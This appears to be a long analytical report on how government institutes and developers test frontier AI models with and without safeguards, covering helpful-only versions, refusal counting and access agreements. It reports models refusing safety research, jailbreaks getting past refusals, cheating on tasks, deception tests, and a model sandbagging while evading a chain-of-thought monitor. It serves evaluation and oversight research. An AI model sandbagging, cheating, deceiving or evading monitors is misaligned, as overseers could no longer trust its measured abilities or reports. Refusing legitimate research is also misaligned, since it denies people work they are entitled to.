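The same two versions of GPT-5 performed very differently on practical tasks. The protected model refused every prompt in the agent tests, where a model works through a task with software tools, and in the long written exercises. The helpful-only version scored 0.975 out of 1 on designing DNA fragments that assemble into a target sequence, 0.579 when the fragments also had to evade screening, and 0.825 on a long exercise in designing plasmids, the small loops of DNA that researchers use to carry genes.

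The model scored only 0.15 on writing code to run a laboratory robot, so removing its refusals revealed little. Doing so can't raise a score beyond what the model is able to do, so a small gap between the two versions may mean either that the safeguards barely interfered or that the model had little ability for them to hide.

### Hacking and software

Developers have published far fewer paired scores for hacking. OpenAI says the outside organisations that tested GPT-5 in biology and cybersecurity had versions with and without safeguards, but the GPT-5 card gives paired scores only for biology. Its results from Pattern Labs, a security company, are for the ordinary reasoning model. The GPT-5.6 card gives one set of outside hacking scores for Sol and none for a helpful-only version.

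Removing safeguards could make little difference on capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which a model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text, because these are a common and legitimate way to train security staff. This is a guess until someone publishes results for the same model with and without safeguards. The difference has probably grown for the finished product, since OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models.

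METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, had both the final and the railfree versions of GPT-5.6 Sol but published no comparison between them. Its report does show that cheating, like refusals, can distort a score. METR estimates the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR trusted neither figure. A comparison of versions with and without safeguards would need to score cheating the same way for both, or the difference in scoring could easily affect the results more than the safeguards do.

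### What pulls a protected score down

Outright refusals are the easiest cause of low scores to deal with, because testers can count them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both a raw score for biology tests and an adjusted score that treats every refusal as a correct answer. On a 60-question test of practical know-how that specialists rarely write down, Astra's raw score was 63.33 per cent and its adjusted score was 90 per cent. Only the adjusted score was above OpenAI's warning threshold of 80 per cent.

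Those percentages correspond to 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 refusals. To reach the threshold, Astra would have needed to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right. It got 86 per cent of the questions it answered right, so it would probably have passed unless the refused ones were much harder. On the other two biology tests where OpenAI gives both figures, the adjustment did not change the verdict. Astra's score rose from 55.78 to 63.11 per cent on virology, against a threshold of 31 per cent, and from 41.36 to 45.37 per cent on correcting laboratory protocols, against a threshold of 54 per cent.

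Counting refusals as successes is cautious, but it gives models higher adjusted scores the more they refuse, and a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent. OpenAI therefore attributes most of the large increases in Astra's scores to the model's safety training rather than to greater ability.

SecureBio also calculates scores on only the questions that a model answered, but these scores can be misleading. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the human pathogen test and still outscored GPT-5.5 under this method, possibly because the few questions it answered were the easy ones.

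Vague or partial answers are harder to count. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to give what it calls safe completions, which help as far as its policy allows but leave out the dangerous details. A grader looking for those details could easily conclude that the model is incapable of producing them, when it was trained to leave them out.

If a tester discards every run that contains a refusal, the results will omit answers that a malicious user could still read. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on a protein-design workflow, the model's responses often included a refusal but then solved much of the task, presented as a safer alternative. At the planning stage, every run contained a refusal statement, yet the model still earned marks. In another case, it declined to recommend a design tool, then listed several suitable ones.

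Classifiers can interrupt a model even when it does not refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards include classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through. A classifier that seldom interrupts a conversation can still greatly lower the score on a long attack, because each step adds another chance of interruption. One of the practice networks that UK AISI used on GPT-5.6 Sol requires 32 steps. If a classifier had a 2 per cent chance of stopping the model at each step (an invented figure), and one stop ended the attempt, the chance of finishing without a stop would be 0.98^32, or about 52 per cent. A model that could otherwise complete the network in seven attempts out of ten would complete it in fewer than four.

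Some products hand riskier requests to a weaker model instead of stopping. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Fable 5 launched with safeguards that automatically reroute such requests in fields such as biology and hacking. A tester who ran a hacking exercise on Fable 5 could measure the stronger model on some steps and the weaker one on others, so the score wouldn't reflect the ability of either model alone.

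### Why harmless questions show so little

The Virology Capabilities Test deliberately leaves out overtly hazardous material, which makes it safer to run and is also why models with safeguards answer it. GPT-5.5 refused none of its questions and only 0.1 per cent of those on the human pathogen test. Bowen and colleagues used harmless chemistry questions for the same reason, as a substitute for testing a model without safeguards.

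LatchBio, a biology software company, saw the same pattern in xAI's Grok 4.6. The model refused more than half of the company's disguised dangerous requests but still scored near the top on ordinary biology, including drug research and single-cell analysis. Well-targeted refusals should have this effect, since they don't block legitimate work.

These questions can show that a model knows virology, but they leave out the stages that the safeguards exist to block, such as getting past DNA screening. They also don't show whether a model can carry a plan from one stage to the next. GPT-5 comfortably beat the human experts on written molecular biology, but its helpful-only version scored slightly below experienced people when it had to program a robot to do the work. A tester who inferred practical skill from the written test would have overestimated how well the model would do with the robot.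 In the agent test with safeguards on, the model refused everything, so inferring its skill from that result would have meant underestimating it on nearly everything else.

### Is a helpful-only model the worst case?

Someone who holds a model's weights can make it riskier than a helpful-only version by training it further for a dangerous task. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how capable such training could make them. Its study, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, calls the method malicious fine-tuning.

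The researchers first trained away the larger model's refusals, then tried to make it as capable as possible in two fields. For biology, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, on tasks related to creating biological threats, and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises and let it write and run code. They then compared the results with those of other open and closed models.

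Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. In biology, that level means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. gpt-oss added at most a little biological ability beyond what open models already offered. OpenAI considered these results when deciding to publish the weights.

OpenAI also asked outside assessors to review the study rather than repeat it, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise to run such experiments. Over several weeks, the assessors saw records of the test runs and details of the training, and recommended improvements. Some of their recommendations changed the final training process. OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others.

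That is a fair reason, and it also suggests that few attackers could have matched the training in 2025. The reviewers could spot a weak method or a missing test, but their review can't replace an independent attempt, in which a second team might have found a better way to train the model. The study is best read as an estimate of what a very capable group could have done with the methods of the time. This estimate is closer to the worst case than a helpful-only test is, but it is not a guaranteed maximum.

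For closed models, too, testers should allow for capability above the helpful-only score. The GPT-5 table shows that a helpful-only version can score lower than the product it came from. A tester who has both should use the higher score on each test as the estimate of minimum capability. For GPT-5 on human pathogens, that would be the protected model's 53.7 per cent rather than the helpful-only version's 42.9. OpenAI describes its capability results as lower bounds because better prompts, longer runs or further training could bring out more.

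Helpful-only training can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with refusals. Apollo Research tested GPT-5 in scenarios designed to elicit deception. The ordinary reasoning model acted deceptively in about 4 per cent of runs and the helpful-only version in 28 per cent. These rates don't describe everyday use, but they are a reason to be careful about treating the helpful-only version as the same model minus its refusals.

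### A model that underperforms on purpose

Comparing test results with and without safeguards assumes that a model tries its best once the safeguards are removed. If a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly (sandbagging), both versions could score low. The tester would then see a small gap between two low scores, just as with a harmless model.

Testers can look for sandbagging by reading the model's chain of thought. METR used another model to check GPT-5's reasoning in 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. Its staff did find GPT-5 reasoning about being in a test, and in one run the model correctly identified the exact exercise. METR thought a sufficiently capable model could undermine its tests, but that GPT-5 was very unlikely to do so undetected.

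By September 2026 that reassurance had weakened. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11 per cent of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a software test, the monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate failures. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model if it tried to underperform covertly.

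Astra did this on instruction, so the experiment shows that it can do so, but not that it tends to. This ability still weakens one of the tools government testers depend on. UK AISI found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out its working, and had much more control over the contents of its chain of thought. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors. It had planned to monitor cyber tests by reading summaries of the model's reasoning, but found that up to 80 per cent of those summaries were missing on long simulated attacks.

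If a model is holding back on tests, testers can partly counter this by training it further and rewarding it for correct answers on dangerous tasks. METR expects to need stronger tests of this sort as models get closer to dangerous levels of ability. Such tests require deeper access than sending prompts to a helpful-only version, and a model that understood the purpose of the training might resist it too.

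### What a protected score can establish

A high score with safeguards on shows that a model has at least that much ability, provided it didn't cheat or see the answers in training. If a model can break into a practice network with all its safeguards on, for example, testers don't need a version without them to raise a concern.

A low score is hard to interpret without the number of refusals. If the model attempted nearly every question and got most of them wrong, it probably lacks the knowledge, unless it was sandbagging. The paired scores support this interpretation for written biology tests, where removing refusals seldom raised the result by more than a few points. Too few pairs are public to support it for hacking tests.

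If a model refused many questions, the tester can give only a range for its score. On Astra's test of practical know-how, the range was 63 to 90 per cent, which included the danger threshold. On GPT-5's agent tests, it was zero to 100 per cent.

To give even a range, the tester must know when a safeguard intervened. If the product quietly switches to a weaker model, or gives a vague answer that looks like a poor one, the tester will mistake some of the interference for inability and set the upper end of the range too low. The tester can ask the developer for a log of every block and reroute, which would at least separate the questions the model got wrong from those it never had a proper chance to answer. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on how fast customers can send requests may prevent testers from making enough attempts for a reliable result.

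## Which model versions did the first government tests use in 2023 and 2024?

US AISI (now CAISI) had a helpful-only version of at least one Anthropic model in 2024. The evidence is an appendix note in a technical report, which describes that version grading another version's answers, not being tested itself. The institutes' published documents on the other government tests of 2023 and 2024 describe the model version only partly or not at all.

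### From Bletchley to the first test before release

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies backed government testing of next-generation models before and after release. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In a press release, the UK government described this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging whether their models were safe.

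The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), sets no terms for testers' access. A company could have honoured it by giving testers the finished product, with every safeguard on, a day before launch. The statement did set a first milestone for the newly created UK AISI, which was to have its tests ready for the next models, including those due out in 2024.

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had made a more specific promise before the summit, to give UK AISI their latest models before release, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first* (2024). On 17 May 2024 the institute wrote, citing press reports, that three of the four major developers had not given UK AISI the access it had requested to their newest models. When companies did give access, testers could usually only send prompts through an API, the interface software uses to send requests to a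 model. API access alone doesn't show whether the safeguards were on, because a developer can offer a helpful-only model through the same interface.

Days later, UK AISI gave a more favourable account in its *Fourth progress report*. The institute said it had tested a frontier model before its release, as the Chancellor had announced in that year's Budget, and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies since Bletchley. It did not name the model or its developer, or describe the version it tested. Both accounts could be true, since UK AISI could have tested one model early in the year and still been waiting for others in May.

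By November 2024 UK AISI had evaluated 16 models, according to *Our First Year*, by Oliver Ilott, then the institute's director, and Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer. They list OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with the institute on testing, but don't say how many of the 16 models it tested before release. They add that the institute can't publish all its results because these often contain sensitive material, so the published reports may be a poor guide to which model versions it usually received.

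### The American agreements

The UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's science secretary, set out the agreement in *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. On 29 August, US AISI announced its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Under these agreements, US AISI would receive major new models from both companies before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It would also work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) noted that the agreements were not legally binding. The parties have since renegotiated them.

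The agreements covered research into both the models' abilities and ways of reducing their risks, but NIST's announcement did not mention versions or safeguards.

Some outside testers had no such agreements. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) found that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company got limited access, and that companies had discretion over the testing of their models.

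### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

US AISI and UK AISI tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. They published their findings on 19 November in a short summary titled *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and a much longer technical report.

In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI identify the model as "claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022", the name customers used to request it from Anthropic. They also call it a pre-deployment version and warn that an updated version might give different results. They most likely tested the release model or a close copy, with its refusal training in place. They don't say that Anthropic removed any safeguards.

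The safeguard tests support this reading. US AISI sent the model harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Without a jailbreak, 98 per cent of the answers scored 1, meaning the model refused, deflected the request or added almost nothing to it. A helpful-only model would have answered most of those requests.

Jailbreaks defeated most of this protection. UK AISI reused, without changes, an attack it had developed against the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgraded model complied with 77.8 per cent of the HarmBench requests UK AISI selected on a single attempt, and with 97.8 per cent at least once in five attempts. In a separate test of harmful tasks carried out with software tools, a simple jailbreak template raised the model's compliance from 12.9 to 84.4 per cent.

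UK AISI also checked whether its main attack made the model less capable. On difficult but harmless science questions, accuracy was 60.6 per cent without the attack and 60.1 per cent with it. Testers in 2024 could therefore get much of the benefit of a helpful-only model by jailbreaking the ordinary one, but the institutes did not report doing so in their capability tests. Jailbreaking has since become less practical for some kinds of request because the strongest safeguards are now much harder to break.

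US AISI needed no such substitute for its biology test. It used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public set on practical laboratory research, such as interpreting DNA sequences and finding faults in experimental procedures. US AISI and UK AISI state that the published biology evaluation did not cover knowledge of biological weapons, so using a helpful-only version would probably have changed the score little. The test also could not show how much the model could help with a weapon. UK AISI did not publish its own biology findings, so outsiders can't tell whether it asked more dangerous questions or which version it used.

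Refusals could have affected some of the other capability tests. One of UK AISI's software tasks was to build a fake copy of Anthropic's API that steals users' access keys. The upgraded Sonnet succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts and its predecessor in 50 per cent. Stricter refusals might have caused the lower rate, but there were few attempts, and the same upgraded model succeeded in 60 per cent in the institutes' next joint report. Chance or a change in the test software could explain the difference. The institutes did not report how often the model refused in any of their capability tests, so readers can't check whether refusals affected the results.

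### The helpful-only grader

An appendix explains that US AISI used a language model to grade the jailbroken answers. An ordinary model might refuse to assess the most harmful exchanges, so staff used what US AISI and UK AISI describe as a "non-public helpful-only version" of the upgraded Sonnet.

To calibrate the grader, staff scored 50 answers by hand, using intuition rather than a written marking scheme. They revised the grader's instructions until its scores were acceptably close to theirs. The final version gave the same score as staff on 32 of the 50 answers and was within one point on 47.

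The appendix shows that Anthropic had made a helpful-only version and that US AISI could use it by 19 November 2024. US AISI probably had it before the model's release on 22 October, because the institutes ran the report's tests during their pre-release access. However, staff could have regraded some answers later.

The note is weak evidence about the capability tests. If US AISI could send grading instructions to a helpful-only model, it could in principle have sent biology questions or hacking tasks too. The institutes report no results from such tests. Anthropic may have allowed testers to use the model only for grading, the testers may have run out of time, or they may have kept the results confidential.

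The report also does not show whether UK AISI had the helpful-only version. UK AISI noted that testers can detect damage from a jailbreak by comparing the jailbroken model with a helpful-only one or by using harmless questions. It used harmless questions for its question-and-answer tests and listed better measurement of the quality of harmful answers as future work. This suggests, but only indirectly, that it either lacked a helpful-only version or had no time to use one.

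### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their findings 13 days later, again as a summary and a technical report. In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) state that the version they tested "did not have the full set of mitigations" planned for the public release. The summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, does not include this statement.

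A model without its full set of mitigations could have complete refusal training and lack only a classifier. It could be a checkpoint from partway through refusal training, which would refuse some dangerous requests and answer others. It could also be helpful-only, but the institutes never use that term for the o1 they tested or say that its refusals were off.

The difference could have a large effect on a score. In the earlier worked example, a product that refused 80 per cent of the tasks scored 14 per cent. A version with some mitigations missing might refuse only 60 per cent and score 28 per cent, which is double the product's score but far below the 70 per cent that a helpful-only version would get. These figures are invented, because the institutes did not report how often o1 refused.

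They also say the model was an early version that had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. They adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tools might do better on many tests. The missing mitigations could have raised o1's scores relative to the finished product's, and the faults could have lowered them. Nobody can work out the net effect from the published results.

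OpenAI published results from its own tests of o1 before and after mitigation. It is not publicly known whether the institutes received the same pre-mitigation version.

Unlike the Sonnet report, the o1 report has no section on safeguards. The institutes don't explain this, but they would have learned little about the finished safeguards by attacking an incomplete set. The o1 report therefore has no figure comparable to Sonnet's 98 per cent to show whether o1's refusals were working.

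US AISI again used LAB-Bench for biology, and UK AISI again withheld its biology findings. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI by reviewing records of the model's hacking attempts, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped it with biology.

### What the scores can bear

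The table gives the main scores from both reports as percentages. In the two hacking tests, a model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. "Best rival" means the highest-scoring model the institutes tested for comparison.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| UK AISI: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36 | 29 | 36 | 46 |
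| US AISI: improving machine-learning programs | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

The "apprentice" tasks suit someone with one to three years' professional experience in cybersecurity. One line in the o1 technical report gives o1's score on them as 46 per cent, but the detailed results and the summary both give it as 36 per cent.

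On most of these tests, the new models performed similarly to or worse than models already on sale. The clearest exception was cryptography, where o1 solved three public challenges that none of the other models tested could solve.

The scores are too imprecise to reveal a small effect from safeguards. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36 per cent on the apprentice tasks in the first report and 46 per cent in the second, where it was the best of the models compared with o1. UK AISI used 14 tasks the first time and 13 the second, so the 10-point rise probably means that Sonnet completed six tasks instead of five. A change of the same size caused by refusals would have been impossible to distinguish from chance.

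Both institutes also warned that they had access for only a "limited period", without giving its length. They expected users to find ways to get better performance from the models after release. They had also spent much less on each task than a person would cost, so more attempts or better software might have raised the scores. Lack of time would have limited the tests even with a helpful-only version. In the o1 report, the institutes say that UK AISI did not have enough time to assess the upper limit of the model's hacking ability.

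### What UK AISI asked for

UK AISI's 2024 essay *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists what the institute thought independent testers needed. It appeared between the Seoul AI summit in May and the institute's anniversary review in November, so it came before either joint report.

The institute wanted a helpful-only version alongside the "Helpful, Honest and Harmless" version that the developer planned to release. It also wanted to turn safeguards on and off and to fine-tune models through an API. It wanted this access to measure how dangerous a model could be and whether its existing protections were sufficient.

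The institute also asked developers to explain which safeguards they planned for release and to share their own test results, so that it could check its methods against theirs. It asked for time as well, estimating that a quick round of automated tests would take one to two weeks, including checks and a report, and that the most thorough testing could take several weeks.

To gain time, the institute considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would resemble the release version but be available earlier. It acknowledged that researchers had not settled how similar a proxy must be. The early o1 illustrates the problem because its mitigations differed from those of the planned release and it had faults that may have lowered its scores.

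The list of requests suggests that testers were not routinely getting everything on it in 2024. UK AISI introduced the list by saying that significant challenges remained and there was still progress to make. In the same essay, it listed breaking safeguards among the methods it was already using to find out what models could do. It would have had little need to do this if every developer had supplied a helpful-only version.

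But the essay doesn't prove that any company had refused a request, or that UK AISI had never received a helpful-only model. The institute said its list came from experience, which could mean it had struggled without this access or had found it useful in some tests. It also said it used fine-tuning, so it could already retrain at least some models, although these may have been open-weight models or ones whose developers sold fine-tuning to any customer. The institute was writing about independent testers in general and said it wanted to start a conversation, not make firm recommendations.

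## What have developers and governments disclosed since 2025 about the versions handed over?

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each said they had given government testers helpful-only models. Anthropic said it had given them to both CAISI and UK AISI, while OpenAI mentioned only UK AISI. In May 2026, the US government said that developers often give CAISI models with fewer safeguards or none, without naming any developer. Google, xAI, Microsoft and Meta have disclosed much less.

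These statements mostly describe months-long working relationships. For an individual model, the public can often learn that an institute tested it, and sometimes that the institute had an early checkpoint, but rarely whether that checkpoint still refused harmful requests.

### Anthropic's statement of September 2025

Anthropic wrote that it had given government testers models ranging "from completely unprotected versions to models with full safeguards". At least some versions lacked refusal training as well as the protections on Anthropic's servers, because Anthropic added that helpful-only variants, which don't refuse, allowed "precise harmful output scoring and capability benchmarking". Without that detail, "completely unprotected" could have meant just that the classifiers were off, since most of the statement is about testing classifiers.

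Of the uses of helpful-only versions, capability benchmarking matters most for judging the risk from stolen weights. The institutes' 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned such a version only as a grader of other answers. Anthropic's statement indicates that by September 2025 these versions were also being used to measure what its models could do.

Anthropic did not say which models had helpful-only variants. It said both institutes tested classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, but it did not connect the helpful-only variants to either model. It also did not disclose what the capability tests covered, their results, their dates or how long the testers had. Its statement would be accurate whether an institute received a helpful-only Opus 4 weeks before the product's release or months after it.

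Anthropic said testers could develop attacks on "base models" before moving on to better-protected ones. In AI research, the term usually means a model that has finished its main training run but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Anthropic probably meant a model without classifiers, since a jailbreak developed on a true base model would be of little use against a finished assistant.

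Besides the models, Anthropic gave the institutes details of how its safeguards were built, a list of known weaknesses and the specific requests its policy prohibits. Testers could also see the classifiers' scores directly, so they knew how close an attempt had come to getting through. They found several universal jailbreaks, and one led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards because a patch would have fixed only that attack. The findings in the statement all concern the safeguards, not what the unprotected model could do.

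On the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute confirmed that both companies had provided "in-depth model access", including tools and safeguard details that were not public. It did not mention helpful-only or unprotected models, but it directed readers to the companies' own accounts, which it probably would not have done if it thought they were wrong on such an important point. Still, the public evidence that the institute had helpful-only models in 2025 comes from the developers.

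### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5

Later statements about particular Claude models are more specific about timing than about safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected disclosures about outside testing in *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The document records that UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and dates the access to 22 September 2025. UK AISI had less than a week to test the snapshot for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour or goals that the developer did not intend.

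Souly, Kirk and colleagues at UK AISI described a similar test in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They examined whether four leading models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to take part in the research. The Opus snapshot was therefore almost certainly not helpful-only.

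This does not mean that Anthropic withheld a helpful-only version. The version with normal training is the right one for testing how a model behaves when nobody asks it to misbehave, because removing refusals can change other behaviour too, as Apollo Research found when it tested GPT-5 for deception. UK AISI may have used the ordinary snapshot to look for sabotage and a helpful-only version to test knowledge of biology. When a system card reports only that an institute had a "pre-release snapshot", readers can't judge whether that version was suitable without knowing the purpose of the test.

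### Mythos Preview in Anthropic's system card

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

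In the model's system card, Anthropic says it gave the model to outside groups "including government organizations". The groups tested it for hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic does not name the government organizations. But it uses the plural, and UK AISI was the only foreign one, so at least one American body probably had the model too, most likely CAISI.

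The card also mentions a helpful-only version "which does not include any safeguards". Anthropic says that, unless it states otherwise, every evaluation in the card used the final snapshot with safeguards on. It says the outside testers instead used pre-release snapshots, some of them early, but does not say which safeguards those snapshots had.

Results on one test differed between snapshots. An unnamed partner gave two unreleased checkpoints a research task in which earlier steps already contained small acts of sabotage, then measured how often the model continued the sabotage. The earlier checkpoint did so in 12 per cent of cases and the later one in 7 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The first figure alone would have considerably overstated the later checkpoint's tendency to continue sabotage. The method closely resembles the one used by Souly and colleagues, so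 the partner may well have been UK AISI.

### UK AISI's own results for Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* six days after the announcement. It reports that the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed to finish "Cooling Tower", a network that includes industrial equipment.

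The institute did not say which version it had, which safeguards were on, or how long it had access, but the results and the system card give some clues.

Anthropic used classifiers to monitor the approved partners' hacking requests but not to block them, because the partners needed the model for security work. Even if UK AISI received the same version as those partners, no cyber classifier would have interrupted its tests. Anthropic did keep strong real-time classifiers on for biology, so a biology test on the partner version could have understated the model's ability.

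The version UK AISI tested may also have kept its refusal training, but refusals probably had little effect on the network attack. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps the model finished across ten attempts, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps each. A model that refused to attack a network would more likely have stopped near the start. The institute also reports that the model got stuck on the ordinary computing parts of Cooling Tower, which suggests a lack of ability. A count of refusals would be better evidence, but the institute did not publish one.

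UK AISI probably had at most six weeks with the model before the announcement on 7 April. Anthropic first made an early version available to its own staff on 24 February, and outside testers are unlikely to have received one sooner. They may have had much less time. One outside partner's tests of AI research ability were "severely time constrained", according to the system card. The card also includes results from outside hacking tests that match UK AISI's in several respects, including the first completion of a company-network test and a failure on an industrial-network test. If those results are UK AISI's, it had done much of its testing before the announcement.

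The institute tested the model again a month later. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes it as having used a "newer Mythos Preview checkpoint". The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but no earlier model had finished Cooling Tower. The word "checkpoint" shows that the model had changed since April, but not whether the safeguards had changed too.

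### Mythos 5 and two meanings of "without safeguards"

Anthropic described outside testers' access more clearly in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two configurations of a single later model. It says that external evaluators test versions "without harmlessness training, with harmlessness training, or both". A version without harmlessness training is helpful-only under Charnock and colleagues' definition, so Anthropic is directly stating that some outside testers receive a helpful-only version. But Anthropic is describing its general practice, and does not say whether the institutes were among the evaluators who had that version.

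The same card uses "without safeguards" in another sense. It describes Mythos 5 that way to distinguish it from Fable 5, which has extra classifiers for biology, hacking and some other subjects. But Anthropic says it also applied real-time classifiers to Mythos 5 to guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. In the Mythos Preview card two months earlier, a version with no safeguards meant a helpful-only model. If Anthropic told a newspaper that a government had tested Mythos 5 "without safeguards", the phrase could mean either a helpful-only version or Mythos 5 without Fable 5's extra classifiers.

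The difference matters for Mythos 5 because Anthropic thought a well-resourced state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance of accessing unsafeguarded Mythos 5 biological capabilities", for instance by stealing the weights. It did not believe such states were prioritising an attempt. A government biology test run with Anthropic's classifiers active could miss some of the capabilities a thief would gain.

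Switching off some safeguards appears to be routine for hacking tests. In its account of incidents during a private company's evaluations, Anthropic says its models ran without the released products' cyber safeguards, "as is standard for cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic has also reported that cyber safeguards were off when UK AISI tested Mythos 5 in July 2026, after the model's release. That test also led to an incident. Neither statement means that the models were helpful-only.

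### What OpenAI gave UK AISI

OpenAI gives more detail than Anthropic about what it switched off. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI tested the biological safeguards on GPT-5 and on ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The testing began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

OpenAI gave the British team "helpful-only" variants "with certain guardrails removed". It also disabled selected mitigations and account bans. The testers saw unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI built custom configurations for the testers as their results came in.

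OpenAI does not say which guardrails stayed, so the word "certain" is ambiguous. It may mean that the variants lacked refusal training but still ran behind some of the filters. It could also mean that OpenAI removed refusals on some subjects and kept them on others, in which case the variants were not fully helpful-only under OpenAI's own definition.

OpenAI also presents the helpful-only variants as an aid to breaking safeguards but, unlike Anthropic, does not mention using them to measure capability. The Future of Life Institute reports in its index that UK AISI tested GPT-5's capabilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, but does not specify which version was used in each test. UK AISI may well have used the variants for both purposes, since it already had access to them.

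The safeguard work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected faults in how it enforced its policy and retrained some classifiers. The OpenAI and UK AISI teams met about once a week, so UK AISI could test the revised safeguards and look for new weaknesses.

### What OpenAI gave CAISI

OpenAI says much less about the version CAISI received. It says CAISI had evaluated its models' abilities in hacking, chemistry, biology and other areas relevant to national security for more than a year. It does not describe the models used, and it never mentions CAISI in connection with a helpful-only variant.

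The one CAISI project it describes in detail tested the security of ChatGPT Agent. Early access helped CAISI's staff understand how the system was built, and they attacked the product after its release. They found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, producing an attack that worked about half the time. In some circumstances, it would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day of hearing about them.

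The faults were in the finished product, so a helpful-only model would have added little. OpenAI may not have mentioned helpful-only access because such access mattered little to the project the company chose to describe, or because CAISI had none in 2025.

The Future of Life Institute's index lists CAISI and UK AISI among nine outside testers of GPT-5 and says that the deepest access any of them received was a "helpful-only" or base model with no filters. OpenAI had already said that UK AISI received helpful-only variants, so the index doesn't show whether CAISI did too.

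According to the index, the longest continuous period that any outside tester had before release was between two and three weeks. UK AISI worked with OpenAI for about three months, but its access may have come in shorter stretches, or much of it may have been to safeguard prototypes and, after release, to ChatGPT Agent. By UK AISI's 2024 estimates, three weeks would allow quick automated tests but might be too short for the most thorough testing. Either institute may have had less time than the maximum in the index.

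### OpenAI's models in 2026

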